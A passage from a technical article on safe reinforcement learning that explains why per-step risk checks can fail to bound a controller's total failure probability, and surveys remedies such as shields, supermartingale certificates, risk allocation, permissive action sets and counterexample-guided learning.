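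A small example shows that the bound cannot be improved in general. At each step, a vehicle either parks for good, which is safe, or drives on, which fails with probability 0.05. Even with unlimited lookahead, driving on has an action risk of exactly 0.05, because the safest continuation is to park at the next step. A vehicle that drives on 200 times fails with probability 99.996%. Scarbro and colleagues point out that looking further ahead may still reduce the risk in a particular system.

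### A fresh allowance at every step

The remaining cause is replanning after each step. Suppose the vehicle plans in $s_0$ to take the first short cut and skip the second. This plan is safe because its risk is 0.19, below the limit of 0.2. The vehicle survives the first short cut and plans again in $s_1$. If the limit for the new plan is again 0.2, the vehicle can now choose the second short cut, at a risk of 0.19. Each plan was safe when the vehicle made it, but taking both short cuts has a total risk of 0.271, measured from $s_0$.

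The planner's first calculation covered the whole run, based on the continuation planned at the time. The error was renewing the full allowance of 0.2 in $s_1$. The first short cut had already used up 0.1, and 90% of runs continue, so the allowance in $s_1$ should have been $(0.2-0.1)/0.9\approx 0.111$. This is enough for the cautious action, which has a risk of 0.1, but not for the short cut. Dividing one allowance among the steps avoids this error. *RECREG* (2026) proves a bound on the whole run when the steps' allowances add up to no more than the permitted total.

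Updating a shield in the middle of a run can cause the same problem. Heck and colleagues study a shield that grows more permissive over time and accepts a new action only if the enlarged shield is still safe. Updating the shield between runs preserves the guarantee. They prove that updating it after every step can allow an unsafe policy, even though every shield in the sequence is safe. Each shield's guarantee applies to a controller that uses that shield for a whole run, but here the controller uses each shield for only one step.

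The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines all three causes for tractability. It permits an action if some policy could keep the risk over a fixed number of steps below a threshold. It has no memory, so it applies the same threshold however much risk the run has already taken. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that the controller may therefore reach a state where no action meets the threshold. The shield then permits the actions whose risk is close to that of the safest one.

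### The two requirements as formulas

For the machine with a 0.5% risk per step, PCTL can express both requirements on the same Markov chain. The local one is

$$P_{\ge 1}\big[\,G\,(\textit{bad}\;\vee\;P_{\le 0.05}[F^{\le 10}\,\textit{bad}])\,\big],$$

where $\vee$ means "or". With probability 1, every state that the run visits is either already bad or leaves at most a 5% risk over the next ten steps. The global requirement is

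$$P_{\le 0.05}[F^{\le 200}\,\textit{bad}],$$

evaluated in the initial state. The machine satisfies the local formula, with 4.9%, and violates the global one, with 63.3%. In the local formula, the bound of 5% stands inside the "always" operator and applies afresh in each visited state. In the global formula it applies once.

For the vehicle, the difference lies in which policies the formula covers. On an MDP, $P_{>\nu}[F\,\textit{bad}]$ is true in a state if every policy exceeds $\nu$. Its negation, $\neg P_{>\nu}[F\,\textit{bad}]$, is therefore true if some policy stays within $\nu$, which means that $V_{\min}(s)\le\nu$. To test an action in this way, one adds to the model an intermediate state for the moment after the controller has chosen the action and before chance has decided the outcome. The minimal risk of this intermediate state is $Q_{\min}(s,a)$. The local check thus requires

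$$\neg P_{>0.2}[F\,\textit{bad}]$$

in every intermediate state that the run visits, while the global bound requires

$$P_{\le 0.2}[F\,\textit{bad}]$$

in the initial state of the policy's induced chain. After each short cut there is some policy that would keep the risk within 0.2, but the vehicle's own policy does not.

A single proof can also show that many controllers satisfy the global formula. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a shielded model and proves that every memoryless policy in it satisfies the formula. Such a result is much stronger than a guarantee that a safe continuation exists after each action.

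A strict local check can stop a controller that easily meets the global bound, so the local requirement is not simply a weaker version of the global one. Suppose a run has a 0.01 probability of entering a state where every action fails with probability 0.5, and is otherwise free of risk. Its total risk is 0.005, far below a threshold of 0.2, but the local check rejects every action in that state because 0.5 exceeds the threshold.

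### Checking the policy from the initial state

If the policy is fixed, a model checker can compute its risk directly, and the gap disappears. For the policy that takes both short cuts, the equations of the induced chain give 0.271. They use the policy's own risk of 0.19 in $s_1$, whereas the local check in $s_0$ uses $V_{\min}(s_1)=0.1$. The risk in each later state results from the policy's own choices, so the calculation needs no assumption about how the policy will continue. It also includes every step up to the horizon and applies the threshold only to the final result.

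The policy being checked must be the rule that the controller actually follows. A planner that replans in each state follows the rule "compute a plan here and take its first action". The chain for this rule contains both short cuts and has a risk of 0.271, whereas checking only the plan made in $s_0$ would give 0.19. The horizon must also cover the whole period of use, since a ten-step check of the failing machine gives 4.9% even from the initial state.

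Scarbro and colleagues used such a calculation to test a shield that looks five steps ahead. Their system steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. In the tests, a small simulated wheeled robot stood in for the aircraft. The team computed the probabilities of leaving the safe area and of getting stuck for runs of 1 to 30 steps. Longer runs were less likely to avoid both. At 30 steps, each calculation took between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds. The results do not isolate the effect of the gap between local and global guarantees, because the network's errors in estimating the position also cause failures.

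Local checks remain attractive because the table of action risks does not depend on the policy, so it can restrict a controller that is still learning. The result of a whole-run check, by contrast, no longer holds once training changes the policy.

### Cost limits, chance constraints and several agents

Some safe-learning methods limit an expected cost instead of a probability. If a bad state costs 1 and ends the run, and costs are not discounted, the expected cost equals the probability of failure, and a limit of $\nu$ is exactly the global bound. Otherwise the expected cost and the probability of failure can differ widely. Suppose a drone incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a forbidden zone. The expected cost is 0.5 whether half of its runs spend one step there or one run in twenty spends ten steps there, but the probability of entering the zone is 50% in the first case and 5%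 in the second.

Discounting creates another difference. If a failure of the machine at step $t$ counts only $0.9^t$, its expected discounted cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}0.9^t\cdot 0.995^{t-1}\cdot 0.005\approx 0.043.$$

The discounted cost is within a limit of 0.05, although the machine fails within 200 steps with probability 63.3%. This cost covers the whole run and uses the actual policy, so the problem is different from that of judging each step separately. It understates the danger because it gives late failures little weight.

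A chance constraint is a condition that must hold with at least a given probability. Control engineers may impose one for each time step or a single joint constraint for the whole run:

$$\Pr(s_t\text{ is bad})\le\nu\ \text{ for each } t\le N\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Pr(s_t\text{ is bad for some } t\le N)\le\nu.$$

Suppose a car has an independent 0.5% chance of being over the lane marking at each step. It satisfies every separate constraint at $\nu=0.05$ by a wide margin, but over 200 steps it crosses the marking at least once with probability 63.3%. The gap between local checks and the global bound is similar, but separate chance constraints average over all runs from the initial state, whereas a local check starts from the state that a particular run has reached. A controller that rarely reaches a high-risk state may therefore satisfy the separate constraints but fail the local check in that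 state.

In systems with several agents, "local" usually refers to a part of the system rather than a moment in time. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a line of ten cars. A learned controller drives each car except the one in front. The global requirement is that the distance between neighbouring cars stays above 0 and below 200 metres. For most of the cars, a separate shield responsible only for the distance to the car ahead is impossible, because a car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it, and after a collision it stands still and can no longer control the distance ahead.

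The solution is to let each shield assume that the car behind will not cause a collision. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption. That shield guarantees that the last car will not hit the one ahead, whose shield can then give the same guarantee to the next car, and so on up the line. In the team's case studies, computing the shields separately in this way took seconds instead of hours. These shields exclude collisions completely, so there is no risk to add up. If each of the nine shields instead allowed a 5% risk over the whole journey, the risk of at least one collision could be as high as 45%, even though each shield had correctly accounted for its own car's risk over time.

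## When checks at each step do bound the total risk

For the line of ten cars, the nine shields' allowances added up to an upper limit of 45% on the risk of a collision. Risk also adds up along a run, and a check at each step guarantees the global bound if it keeps the run's total risk within $\nu$.

### The accounting rule

Take any policy, and let a run that enters a bad state stay there. The minimal risk $V_{\min}(s_t)$ changes as the run moves from state to state. If the controller takes $a_t$ in $s_t$, the average minimal risk of the next state is $Q_{\min}(s_t,a_t)$, by definition. On average, the minimal risk therefore rises by the excess risk

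$$e_t=Q_{\min}(s_t,a_t)-V_{\min}(s_t),$$

which is 0 once the run has failed. Adding up the first $n$ rises gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\min}(s_n)]=V_{\min}(s_0)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}e_t\Big].$$

The left side is at least the probability of having failed by step $n$, because $V_{\min}(s_n)$ is 1 on the runs that have failed and never negative on the others. Letting $n$ grow gives the accounting rule:

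$$\Pr(F\,\textit{bad})\;\le\;V_{\min}(s_0)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}e_t\Big].$$

The first term is the risk that no policy can avoid, and the second is the risk that this policy adds.

For the vehicle that takes both short cuts, the rule gives the sum already worked out:

$$0.1+0.09+0.9\cdot 0.09=0.271.$$

For the vehicle that tosses a coin before each short cut and reaches $s_1$ in 95% of its runs, it gives 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.09 + 0.95 · 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.18775, which also matches the earlier result.

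In both cases the rule gives the exact risk. It does so whenever $V_{\min}(s_t)$ tends to 1 on runs that fail and to 0 on all others, which always happens with exact values and unlimited time. Once a run has failed, $V_{\min}(s_t)$ stays at 1. On a run that never fails, $V_{\min}(s_t)$ is at most the probability that the controller will still fail, which tends to 0 by a theorem of Paul Lévy. The rule can overstate the risk if the table contains upper bounds instead of exact values. For example, if the table lists a minimal risk of 0.01 instead of 0 for a safely parked vehicle, the rule counts a risk of 0.01 for every run that ends there, although none of those runs fail.

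The global bound therefore requires the expected sum of excess risks to be at most $\nu-V_{\min}(s_0)$, which is 0.1 for the vehicle at $\nu=0.2$. Some shields track the risk taken so far, and Heck and colleagues analyse theirs with the same kind of sum along a single history. Four other approaches bound the total risk without tracking past risk.

### A threshold of zero

If $\nu=0$, the check permits only actions with an action risk of 0. Such an action leads only to states with a minimal risk of 0, and each of these states has at least one such action. A run that starts with $V_{\min}(s_0)=0$ therefore stays in states with a minimal risk of 0, and both terms of the accounting rule are 0.

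At this threshold the check blocks no safe policy, because a policy that sometimes takes an action with a positive action risk also fails with positive probability and so violates the requirement. Heck and colleagues attribute both guarantees to the 2018 work that introduced shielding for reinforcement learning. According to *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a newer method that lets the controller choose how to allocate a risk budget reduces to almost the same shield when safety must be certain.

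The check requires only information about which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. It therefore treats a one-in-a-billion chance of failure the same as a one-in-two chance. If some risk is unavoidable, as at the vehicle's crossing, no policy meets a threshold of zero.

The idea still applies at a positive threshold if the check permits only actions with no excess risk. The total risk is then exactly $V_{\min}(s_0)$, but the rest of the allowance goes unused. At $\nu=0.2$, the check would stop the vehicle from taking either short cut, although taking just one of them is safe.

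The share of actions that such a shield allows depends on the controller. Heck and colleagues tested one on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. An agent trained only for reward fell into the pit with probability 0.125, which already met a threshold of 0.2, but the shield allowed only 2% of its actions. In a power-management task, the shield allowed 98.1% of the actions of an agent trained to be cautious, whose risk without a shield was 0.063.

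### Certificates that do not rise on average

A local check can also use the policy's own future behaviour instead of the safest continuation. It then needs a certificate like those of Chatterjee and colleagues, here a function $C$ that gives every state a number of at least 0 and every bad state the number 1. In every other state it must satisfy

$$\sum_{s'}P^{\pi}(s,s')\,C(s')\le C(s),$$

so that its value does not rise on average under the policy $\pi$. A random quantity with this property is a supermartingale. The proof of the global bound follows the accounting rule. The average of $C(s_n)$ is at most $C(s_0)$ and at least the probability of having failed by step $n$, so the policy fails with probability at most $C(s_0)$. It is safe if $C(s_0)\le\nu$.

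For the vehicle that takes only the first short cut, the values 0.2, 0.11 and 0.1 for $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ form a certificate. The average after a step from $s_0$ is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.11 = 0.199, which is below 0.2. From $s_1$ it is 0.1, which is below 0.11, and from $s_2$ it is exactly 0.1. If the vehicle also takes the second short cut, the average after $s_1$ is 0.19, which exceeds 0.11, so the test fails. Raising $C(s_1)$ to 0.19 would pass that test, but $C(s_0)$ would then have to be at least 0.271.

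In a finite model, every safe policy can in principle meet this condition, because the policy's own probability of failure from each state is always a certificate. Finding a certificate is harder when positions and speeds vary continuously, because no program can then list a value for every state.

A neural network can represent the certificate instead. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) used this idea to prove that learned controllers stabilise a system. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, extended it to controllers that must reach a target without first entering a bad state. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, meets four conditions:

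- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 in every initial state.
- It is at least $1/\nu$ in every bad state.
- Outside the target, wherever its value is at most $1/\nu$, it falls on average by at least some fixed $\varepsilon>0$ per step.

For $\nu=0.1$, the value must grow from at most 1 to at least 10 before the system can fail. A non-negative quantity that does not rise on average grows tenfold with probability at most 1/10, so the probability of failure is at most 1/10. Because the value falls steadily on average and cannot drop below 0, a run cannot go on forever without either reaching the target or climbing to $1/\nu$. With no target and $\varepsilon=0$, the conditions reduce to those of a plain safety certificate, scaled by $1/\nu$.

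Žikelić and colleagues train the policy and certificate networks together. A learner adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at sample states. A verifier then lays a grid over the state space and checks that the certificate's value falls on average by at least a set margin at each grid point. The margin depends on the grid spacing and on how quickly the system and the networks can change between neighbouring points, so passing the test at the grid points proves the condition between them too. The verifier also bounds the certificate's values over whole grid cells in the initial and bad regions. Any violation goes back to the learner as a new sample, and the verifier refines the grid.

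On three small tasks, the method proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding obstacles. A simpler method first learned a certificate for reaching the target, then derived a safety bound from it. It proved 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

In a second experiment, the team started with policies given only a fifth of the usual initial training. With the policy held fixed, the search for a certificate failed on all three tasks. When the learner could also change the policy, it proved bounds of 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for avoiding obstacles, but still failed on the pendulum. The 96.7% exceeds the result obtained from the better-trained starting policy, so these percentages depend on chance in the search as well as on the controllers.

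The method therefore rejects safe policies when it finds no certificate for them. The network may be unable to represent a certificate, or the extra margin may be too large. A finer grid reduces the margin, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Dividing the allowance in advance

Control engineers often divide a total allowance among the steps before the run begins. They rely on Boole's inequality, also called the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

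$$\Pr(s_t\text{ is bad for some }t\le N)\le\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Pr(s_t\text{ is bad})\le\sum_{t=1}^{N}\nu_t\le\nu.$$

The designer chooses shares $\nu_t$ that add up to at most $\nu$ and requires the probability of a violation at each step $t$ to be at most $\nu_t$. This turns one joint chance constraint into $N$ separate ones, which are easier to calculate with.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calls the method risk allocation and credits it to Ono and Williams in 2008. It treats risk as a limited resource and optimises the shares to minimise cost, giving more risk to the steps where it reduces cost the most. *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020) describes fixing the shares beforehand as a way to keep the constraints linear and simplify the calculations during operation. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online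 Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) instead adjusts the allocation during operation.

The same division works for excess risks. If the excess risk at step $t$ never exceeds a cap $c_t$, the accounting rule limits the total risk to $V_{\min}(s_0)+\sum_t c_t$. At $\nu=0.2$ the vehicle has 0.1 to distribute. Two caps of 0.05 rule out both short cuts for a vehicle that does not randomise, since each adds 0.09. Giving the whole 0.1 to $s_0$ permits only the first short cut, and giving it to $s_1$ permits only the second. Even at $\nu=0.271$, where taking both short cuts is safe, no division permits both. They need caps totalling 0.18, but only 0.171 is available, because the sum counts the second 0.09 in full even though 10% of runs never reach the second short cut.

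The union bound overestimates the total risk most when failures at different steps tend to occur in the same run. Suppose a car has an independent 0.025% chance of being over the lane marking at each of 200 steps. The union bound gives 5%, and the true probability of at least one crossing is 4.9%. If instead the car drifts over the marking in one run out of a hundred and stays there for 20 steps, the true probability is 1%, but the probabilities at each step add up to 0.01 · 20 = 20%. This car fails the check however a 5% allowance is divided among the steps, although its true risk is a fifth of that allowance.

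One alternative to Boole's inequality is to find an ellipsoid that contains the random outcome with the required probability and constrain the whole ellipsoid to lie in the safe region. *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019) notes that this is generally more conservative.

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) avoids the approximation. It adds one bit to the state. The bit starts at 1 and switches permanently to 0 if the run leaves the safe area, so its average value at the end is exactly the probability of a safe run. The algorithm gives the controller a reward if the bit is still 1 at the end and computes the best policy for that reward. It then searches for the smallest reward that makes the policy safe enough.

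The optimal policy uses the whole risk allowance, and may do so by choosing at random, before the run, between two deterministic policies. At $\nu=0.1$, for example, a controller could use a policy with a 2% risk in five runs out of six and one with a 50% risk in the sixth. Schmid and colleagues concede that such policies can be controversial in many applications, because they may recommend actions that are likely to violate safety when all the safe ones perform poorly on the control objective.

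Both methods need a finite horizon. Over unlimited time, the shares would have to shrink towards zero, which is impossible if noise causes some minimum risk at every step. Schmid and colleagues point out that a violation is then often certain, so engineers tend to settle for separate constraints on each step when a system has to run indefinitely.

### Sets of actions that are safe in every combination

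A learner needs to change its policy, but a certificate for a single policy covers only that policy. One can instead compute a set of allowed actions for each state such that every policy that uses only these actions meets the global bound. The learner can then explore using these actions without further checks.

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) develops this idea for controllers that must adapt during operation, such as when an action becomes unavailable. The method attaches a penalty to every forbidden action and looks for the safe choice of allowed actions with the lowest total penalty. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. The method translates the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem with some yes-or-no variables. The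 solver finds increasingly permissive solutions as it runs, and the user can stop it early.

Allowing every action that some safe policy uses can also allow unsafe policies. The vehicle's three safe deterministic policies at $\nu=0.2$ together use both actions in both states, so allowing all of those actions also permits the unsafe policy that takes both short cuts. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example, in which three safe policies combine into one with a risk of 0.36, above the threshold of 0.3.

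Junges and colleagues consider a robot that knows the transition probabilities but not the costs of its actions, such as the fuel needed on different surfaces. It can learn these costs only by moving around, so its exploration must already be safe. To find suitable sets, they use a variable $y_{s,a}$, which is true if action $a$ is allowed in $s$, and a number $p_s$ between 0 and 1 for each state. A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy four conditions:

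$$p_{s_0}\le\nu,$$

$$\text{at least one } y_{s,a}\text{ is true in every state } s,$$

$$p_s=1\ \text{ in every bad state},$$

$$y_{s,a}\;\Rightarrow\; p_s\ge\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,p_{s'}.$$

The last condition ensures that the expected value of $p_s$ does not rise from one step to the next, whichever allowed action the robot takes. Every allowed policy therefore fails with probability at most $p_{s_0}$.

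For the vehicle at $\nu=0.2$, the solver can allow both actions in $s_0$ and only the cautious one in $s_1$, with $p=(0.19,\,0.1,\,0.1)$. It can also allow only the cautious action in $s_0$ and both in $s_1$, with $p=(0.19,\,0.19,\,0.1)$. It can't allow both actions in both states, because the last condition would then require $p_{s_0}$ to be at least 0.271, which exceeds $\nu$. Each of the two solutions therefore excludes one safe deterministic policy.

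To find the cheapest safe policy, Junges and colleagues repeat the following steps:

1. The solver finds safe sets of actions that allow at least one new policy. An added constraint excludes policies that the algorithm has already considered.
2. The robot explores within these sets and learns the cheapest policy they allow, using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It records the true cost of every action it tries.
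3. The algorithm computes the cheapest policy for the whole MDP, ignoring safety and using known lower limits for costs that the robot has not yet observed. No safe policy can cost less than this.
4. The search stops if the learned policy meets the cost target or matches the lower bound from step 3. It also stops when no new safe sets exist.

If the second short cut saves the vehicle more time than the first, a first round that allows the short cut only in $s_0$ excludes the best deterministic policy, which becomes available when a later round allows the short cut in $s_1$.

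The experiments used models with 455 to 1,495 states. In a grid where a robot had to avoid a randomly moving janitor, the algorithm found a policy with the optimal cost of 88.6 in the first round. It could not prove that the policy was optimal, because its lower bound was 84. For an explorer that had to stay in radio contact, the first policy in the largest model had a cost of 163.1. After seven rounds, the best policy had a cost of 78.2, compared with an optimum of 72.9. The lower bound was only 0.42, because an explorer that ignores safety can use very little energy by never communicating.

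The experiments also showed that the number of allowed actions can be a misleading measure of freedom. A solver that maximises this number often restricts the robot to a small part of the model and allows every action in states the robot can no longer reach. Junges and colleagues suggest counting only actions in reachable states, but their attempts to guide the solver towards particular states slowed it down drastically.

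Repeating the search recovers policies that a single solution excludes, but in the worst case it has to go through every safe deterministic policy. A compact description of all of them is unlikely to exist. Junges and colleagues construct a model with $n$ choices in a row, where taking any $n/2$ of the riskier actions breaks the bound, but taking fewer does not. For $n=40$, there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of the riskier actions.

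Some safe policies fit into none of these sets. A vehicle that tosses a coin before each short cut has a risk of only 0.18775, but it needs both actions in both states, and any set that allows all of these also allows the vehicle to take both short cuts with certainty. A vehicle that tosses one coin at the start and then takes exactly one of the two short cuts has a risk of 0.19. The sets exclude this policy too, because the actions they allow in $s_1$ cannot depend on what the vehicle did in $s_0$.

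## Counterexamples to a probability bound and learning from them

A learner can propose a complete policy and have a model checker test it against the global bound, instead of restricting its actions in advance. This lets it use safe policies that every safe restriction would rule out, such as tossing a coin before each short cut. If a policy fails the test, a counterexample helps the learner decide what to change by showing the runs on which the policy fails.

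### Why one failing run is not enough

A single possible run that ends in a crash refutes the requirement that a vehicle never crashes, but not the requirement that it crashes with probability at most 20%. Refuting a probability bound $\nu$ takes a set of runs whose probabilities add up to more than $\nu$. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) requires each run in the set to stop at its first bad state, so no run continues another and the sum counts no probability twice.

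A single run is a counterexample to the bound only if its probability exceeds $\nu$, as it did for the robot that moved right until it left its grid.

The probabilities come from the model. Ten crashes in test drives are not a counterexample in this sense, because they don't show how likely a crash is.

Consider again the controller that always uses the careful procedure, where each attempt fails with probability 0.1 and returns to the start with probability 0.6. Its total risk of 0.25 violates a threshold of $\nu=0.2$. The most probable violating runs are:

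| Run | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| fails on attempt 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| fails on attempt 2 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| fails on attempt 3 | 0.036 | 0.196 |
| fails on attempt 4 | 0.0216 | 0.2176 |

These four runs form a counterexample, and no three runs do. At $\nu=0.249$, the smallest counterexample has eleven runs. Han and colleagues prove that a finite set is always enough to refute an "at most" requirement, because the combined probability of finitely many failing runs can come as close to the total risk as necessary. Refuting a "strictly less than" requirement can require an infinite set. The controller's risk is exactly 0.25, so it violates a requirement that the risk be strictly less than 0.25, but only the infinite set of all failing runs reaches that total.

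### Finding the most probable violating runs

The equations that a model checker solves give the total risk without listing a single run, so finding a counterexample takes a second algorithm. To keep the set small, the algorithm should collect the most probable runs first. Han and colleagues turn this into a route-finding problem. They treat the Markov chain as a road map in which the step from $s$ to $s'$ has the length $-\ln P(s,s')$. The probability of a run is the product of its step probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

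$$-\ln\big(P(s_0,s_1)\cdot P(s_1,s_2)\cdots\big)=-\ln P(s_0,s_1)-\ln P(s_1,s_2)-\dots$$

The most probable run to a bad state is therefore the shortest route. For the careful procedure, a return to the start has length 0.511 and a failure has length 2.303, so the run that fails on the second attempt has length 2.813, which corresponds to a probability of 0.06.

Finding the second-shortest route, the third-shortest and so on is known as the k shortest paths problem. Here the number of routes needed isn't known in advance, so the algorithm has to produce them one at a time and stop once their total probability exceeds $\nu$. If the requirement has a step bound, the routes must also stay within that bound, and Han and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm to handle this.

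A counterexample can require an enormous number of runs. If a system tosses a fair coin 30 times before anything else happens, no run has a probability above $2^{-30}$, and a counterexample at $\nu=0.2$ needs more than 214 million runs. Han and colleagues found that the number of runs grew doubly exponentially with the parameters of a protocol that computers in a ring use to elect a leader. They proposed describing the runs by a pattern instead of listing them. For the careful procedure, the pattern would be "return to the start any number of times, then fail".

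### A critical part of the model

A counterexample can also be a critical subsystem, which is a part of the model where the probability of reaching a bad state already exceeds $\nu$. It can represent infinitely many runs because it may contain loops. For the careful procedure, the start and failure states are enough to form a critical subsystem, and they account for the whole risk of 0.25.

*Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) illustrates both kinds of counterexample with the following chain, whose states are renamed here.

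| From | Next states |
|---|---|
| start | a (0.5), b (0.25), d (0.25) |
| a | b (0.5), bad (0.5) |
| b | a (0.5), c (0.5) |
| c | a (0.7), bad (0.3) |
| d | e (1) |
| e | bad (0.5), f (0.5) |
| f | d (0.25), e (0.25), safe (0.5) |

The total risk is 11/12. For $\nu=0.4$, the search for short routes finds start–a–bad with probability 0.25, start–d–e–bad with 0.125, and start–b–a–bad with 0.0625. These add up to 0.4375, which exceeds 0.4, so the three routes are enough for a counterexample.

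The three runs pass through six states. A critical subsystem needs only four: start, a, b and bad. Within it, the risk $x$ of each state satisfies

$$x_a=0.5+0.5\,x_b,\qquad x_b=0.5\,x_a,\qquad x_{start}=0.5\,x_a+0.25\,x_b,$$

which gives $x_a=2/3$, $x_b=1/3$ and $x_{start}=5/12\approx 0.417$. The runs that go back and forth between a and b make up for leaving out d and e. The fewest runs and the fewest states can thus lead to different counterexamples.

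A constraint solver can find the smallest critical subsystem. For each state, it chooses a value $x_s$ that is 1 if the subsystem includes the state and 0 otherwise, together with a number $p_s$ between 0 and 1 for the risk within the subsystem. Ábrahám and colleagues give the following program for a chain without states from which failure is impossible:

$$\text{minimise}\quad -\tfrac12\,p_{s_0}+\sum_s x_s$$

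$$\text{subject to}\quad p_{s_0}>\nu,$$

$$p_s=x_s\ \text{ in every bad state},$$

$$p_s\le x_s\ \text{ and }\ p_s\le\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,p_{s'}\ \text{ in every other state}.$$

The sum counts the states in the subsystem. The first term always counts for less than one state, so it only breaks ties between subsystems of equal size, favouring the one with the higher risk.

*Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019) proves that finding the smallest subsystem is NP-complete even for chains without loops. In its experiments, the exact method often ran out of time, and faster heuristics nearly always found subsystems at least as small as the exact method's best after 30 minutes. One simple heuristic adds the states of the most probable runs until the subsystem is critical. On the chain above, it ends with six states instead of four.

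A small subsystem is useful to a learner because it rules out many policies at once. Any memoryless policy that makes the same choices in the subsystem's states has the same risk there, so it violates the bound whatever it does elsewhere. Suppose that an MDP has 20 states with four actions each, and a policy's critical subsystem involves choices in five of them. The counterexample then rules out $4^{15}$ policies, about a billion. For this purpose, having few states in a counterexample matters more than having few runs.

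### Learning from an expert and from counterexamples

The best-known use of counterexamples in learning from demonstrations is Zhou and Li's counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning (CEGAL). Ordinary apprenticeship learning chooses reward weights that favour the expert over the policies found so far. CEGAL also looks for weights that favour safe policies over the counterexamples.

Both comparisons use expected features. Let $\mu_E$ be the average discounted feature totals of the expert's demonstrations, $\mu_\pi$ those of a policy $\pi$, and $\mu_c$ those of the runs in a counterexample $c$. From the safe policies found so far, $\Pi_S$, and the counterexamples found so far, $C$, the learner computes the weight vector $\omega$ that solves

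$$\max_{\|\omega\|\le 1}\ \min_{\pi,\tilde\pi\in\Pi_S,\;c\in C}\ \omega^{T}\big(k(\mu_E-\mu_\pi)+(1-k)(\mu_{\tilde\pi}-\mu_c)\big).$$

Geometrically, each vector is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The weights define a direction in this space, chosen so that the expert lies as far as possible beyond the safe policies and the safe policies lie as far as possible beyond the counterexamples. Support vector machines, a standard classification method, also maximize a margin. The number $k$, between 0 and 1, balances imitation against safety. At $k=1$ the counterexamples have no influence, and the method is ordinary apprenticeship learning.

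An invented example with two features shows what $k$ does. The first feature measures time near the goal and the second measures time near danger. Let the expert's vector be (8, 1), that of a single safe policy (2, 0), and that of a single counterexample (8, 5). The expert minus the safe policy is (6, 1), and the safe policy minus the counterexample is (–6, –5). The best weights point in the direction of the mixture:

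| $k$ | Direction of the weights | Effect on the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 1) | seeks the goal, and slightly favours danger |
| 0.75 | (3, –0.5) | seeks the goal and avoids danger |
| 0.5 | (0, –2) | avoids danger and ignores the goal |
| 0.25 | (–3, –3.5) | avoids danger and the goal |

Pure imitation gives danger a positive weight here because the expert came closer to danger than the conservative safe policy did. If $k$ is too small, the learner also avoids the goal, because the failing runs spent time near the goal too.

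CEGAL adjusts $k$ as it goes:

1. The user supplies a safe policy, which may be useless for the task. In the grid world, staying in the first cell is enough. The learner computes a first imitation policy, sets $k$ to 1 and sets a lower limit for $k$ to 0.
2. The model checker PRISM tests the current policy against the PCTL formula.
3. If the policy is safe and its feature vector is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, the algorithm returns it. If it is safe but further away, it joins $\Pi_S$, the lower limit rises to the current $k$, and $k$ returns to 1.
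4. If the policy is unsafe, a separate tool computes a counterexample, which joins $C$. If $k$ is already within a small distance $\sigma$ of its lower limit, the algorithm stops and returns the safe policy closest to the expert. Otherwise it moves $k$ towards the lower limit by a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the distance.
5. The learner computes new weights and the best policy for them, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

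With $\alpha=0.5$, $k$ falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and so on as long as the policies are unsafe. If the policy at 0.25 is safe, the lower limit becomes 0.25 and the next attempts use 1, 0.625 and 0.4375. The algorithm thus keeps searching for a safe policy that gives more weight to imitation.

Zhou and Li prove that the algorithm ends and that its result is safe and at least as close to the expert as the initial policy. The result may be the initial policy itself, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. Closeness matters for reward because $\omega$ has length at most 1, so the rewards of two policies can't differ by more than the distance between their feature vectors. In the experiments $\varepsilon$ was 10, on a scale where a single feature's total can reach 100.

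The proof that the algorithm ends also gives little practical assurance. Zhou and Li set $\sigma$ to $10^{-5}$, which guarantees only that each increase of the lower limit is at least $5\cdot 10^{-6}$, so there could be up to 200,000 increases. They therefore stopped the algorithm after 50 rounds. One round took about 1.4 seconds on a grid with 64 cells and almost a minute on one with 4,096.

Listing violating runs can be slow when $\nu$ is large. Zhou and Li suggest using a smaller threshold for this step, so the learner receives only the most probable failures. This doesn't affect the safety guarantee, which comes from the test in step 2. That test covers whole runs, so an accepted policy has no gap between local and global safety within the model.

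### Results on a grid, a pole and a car

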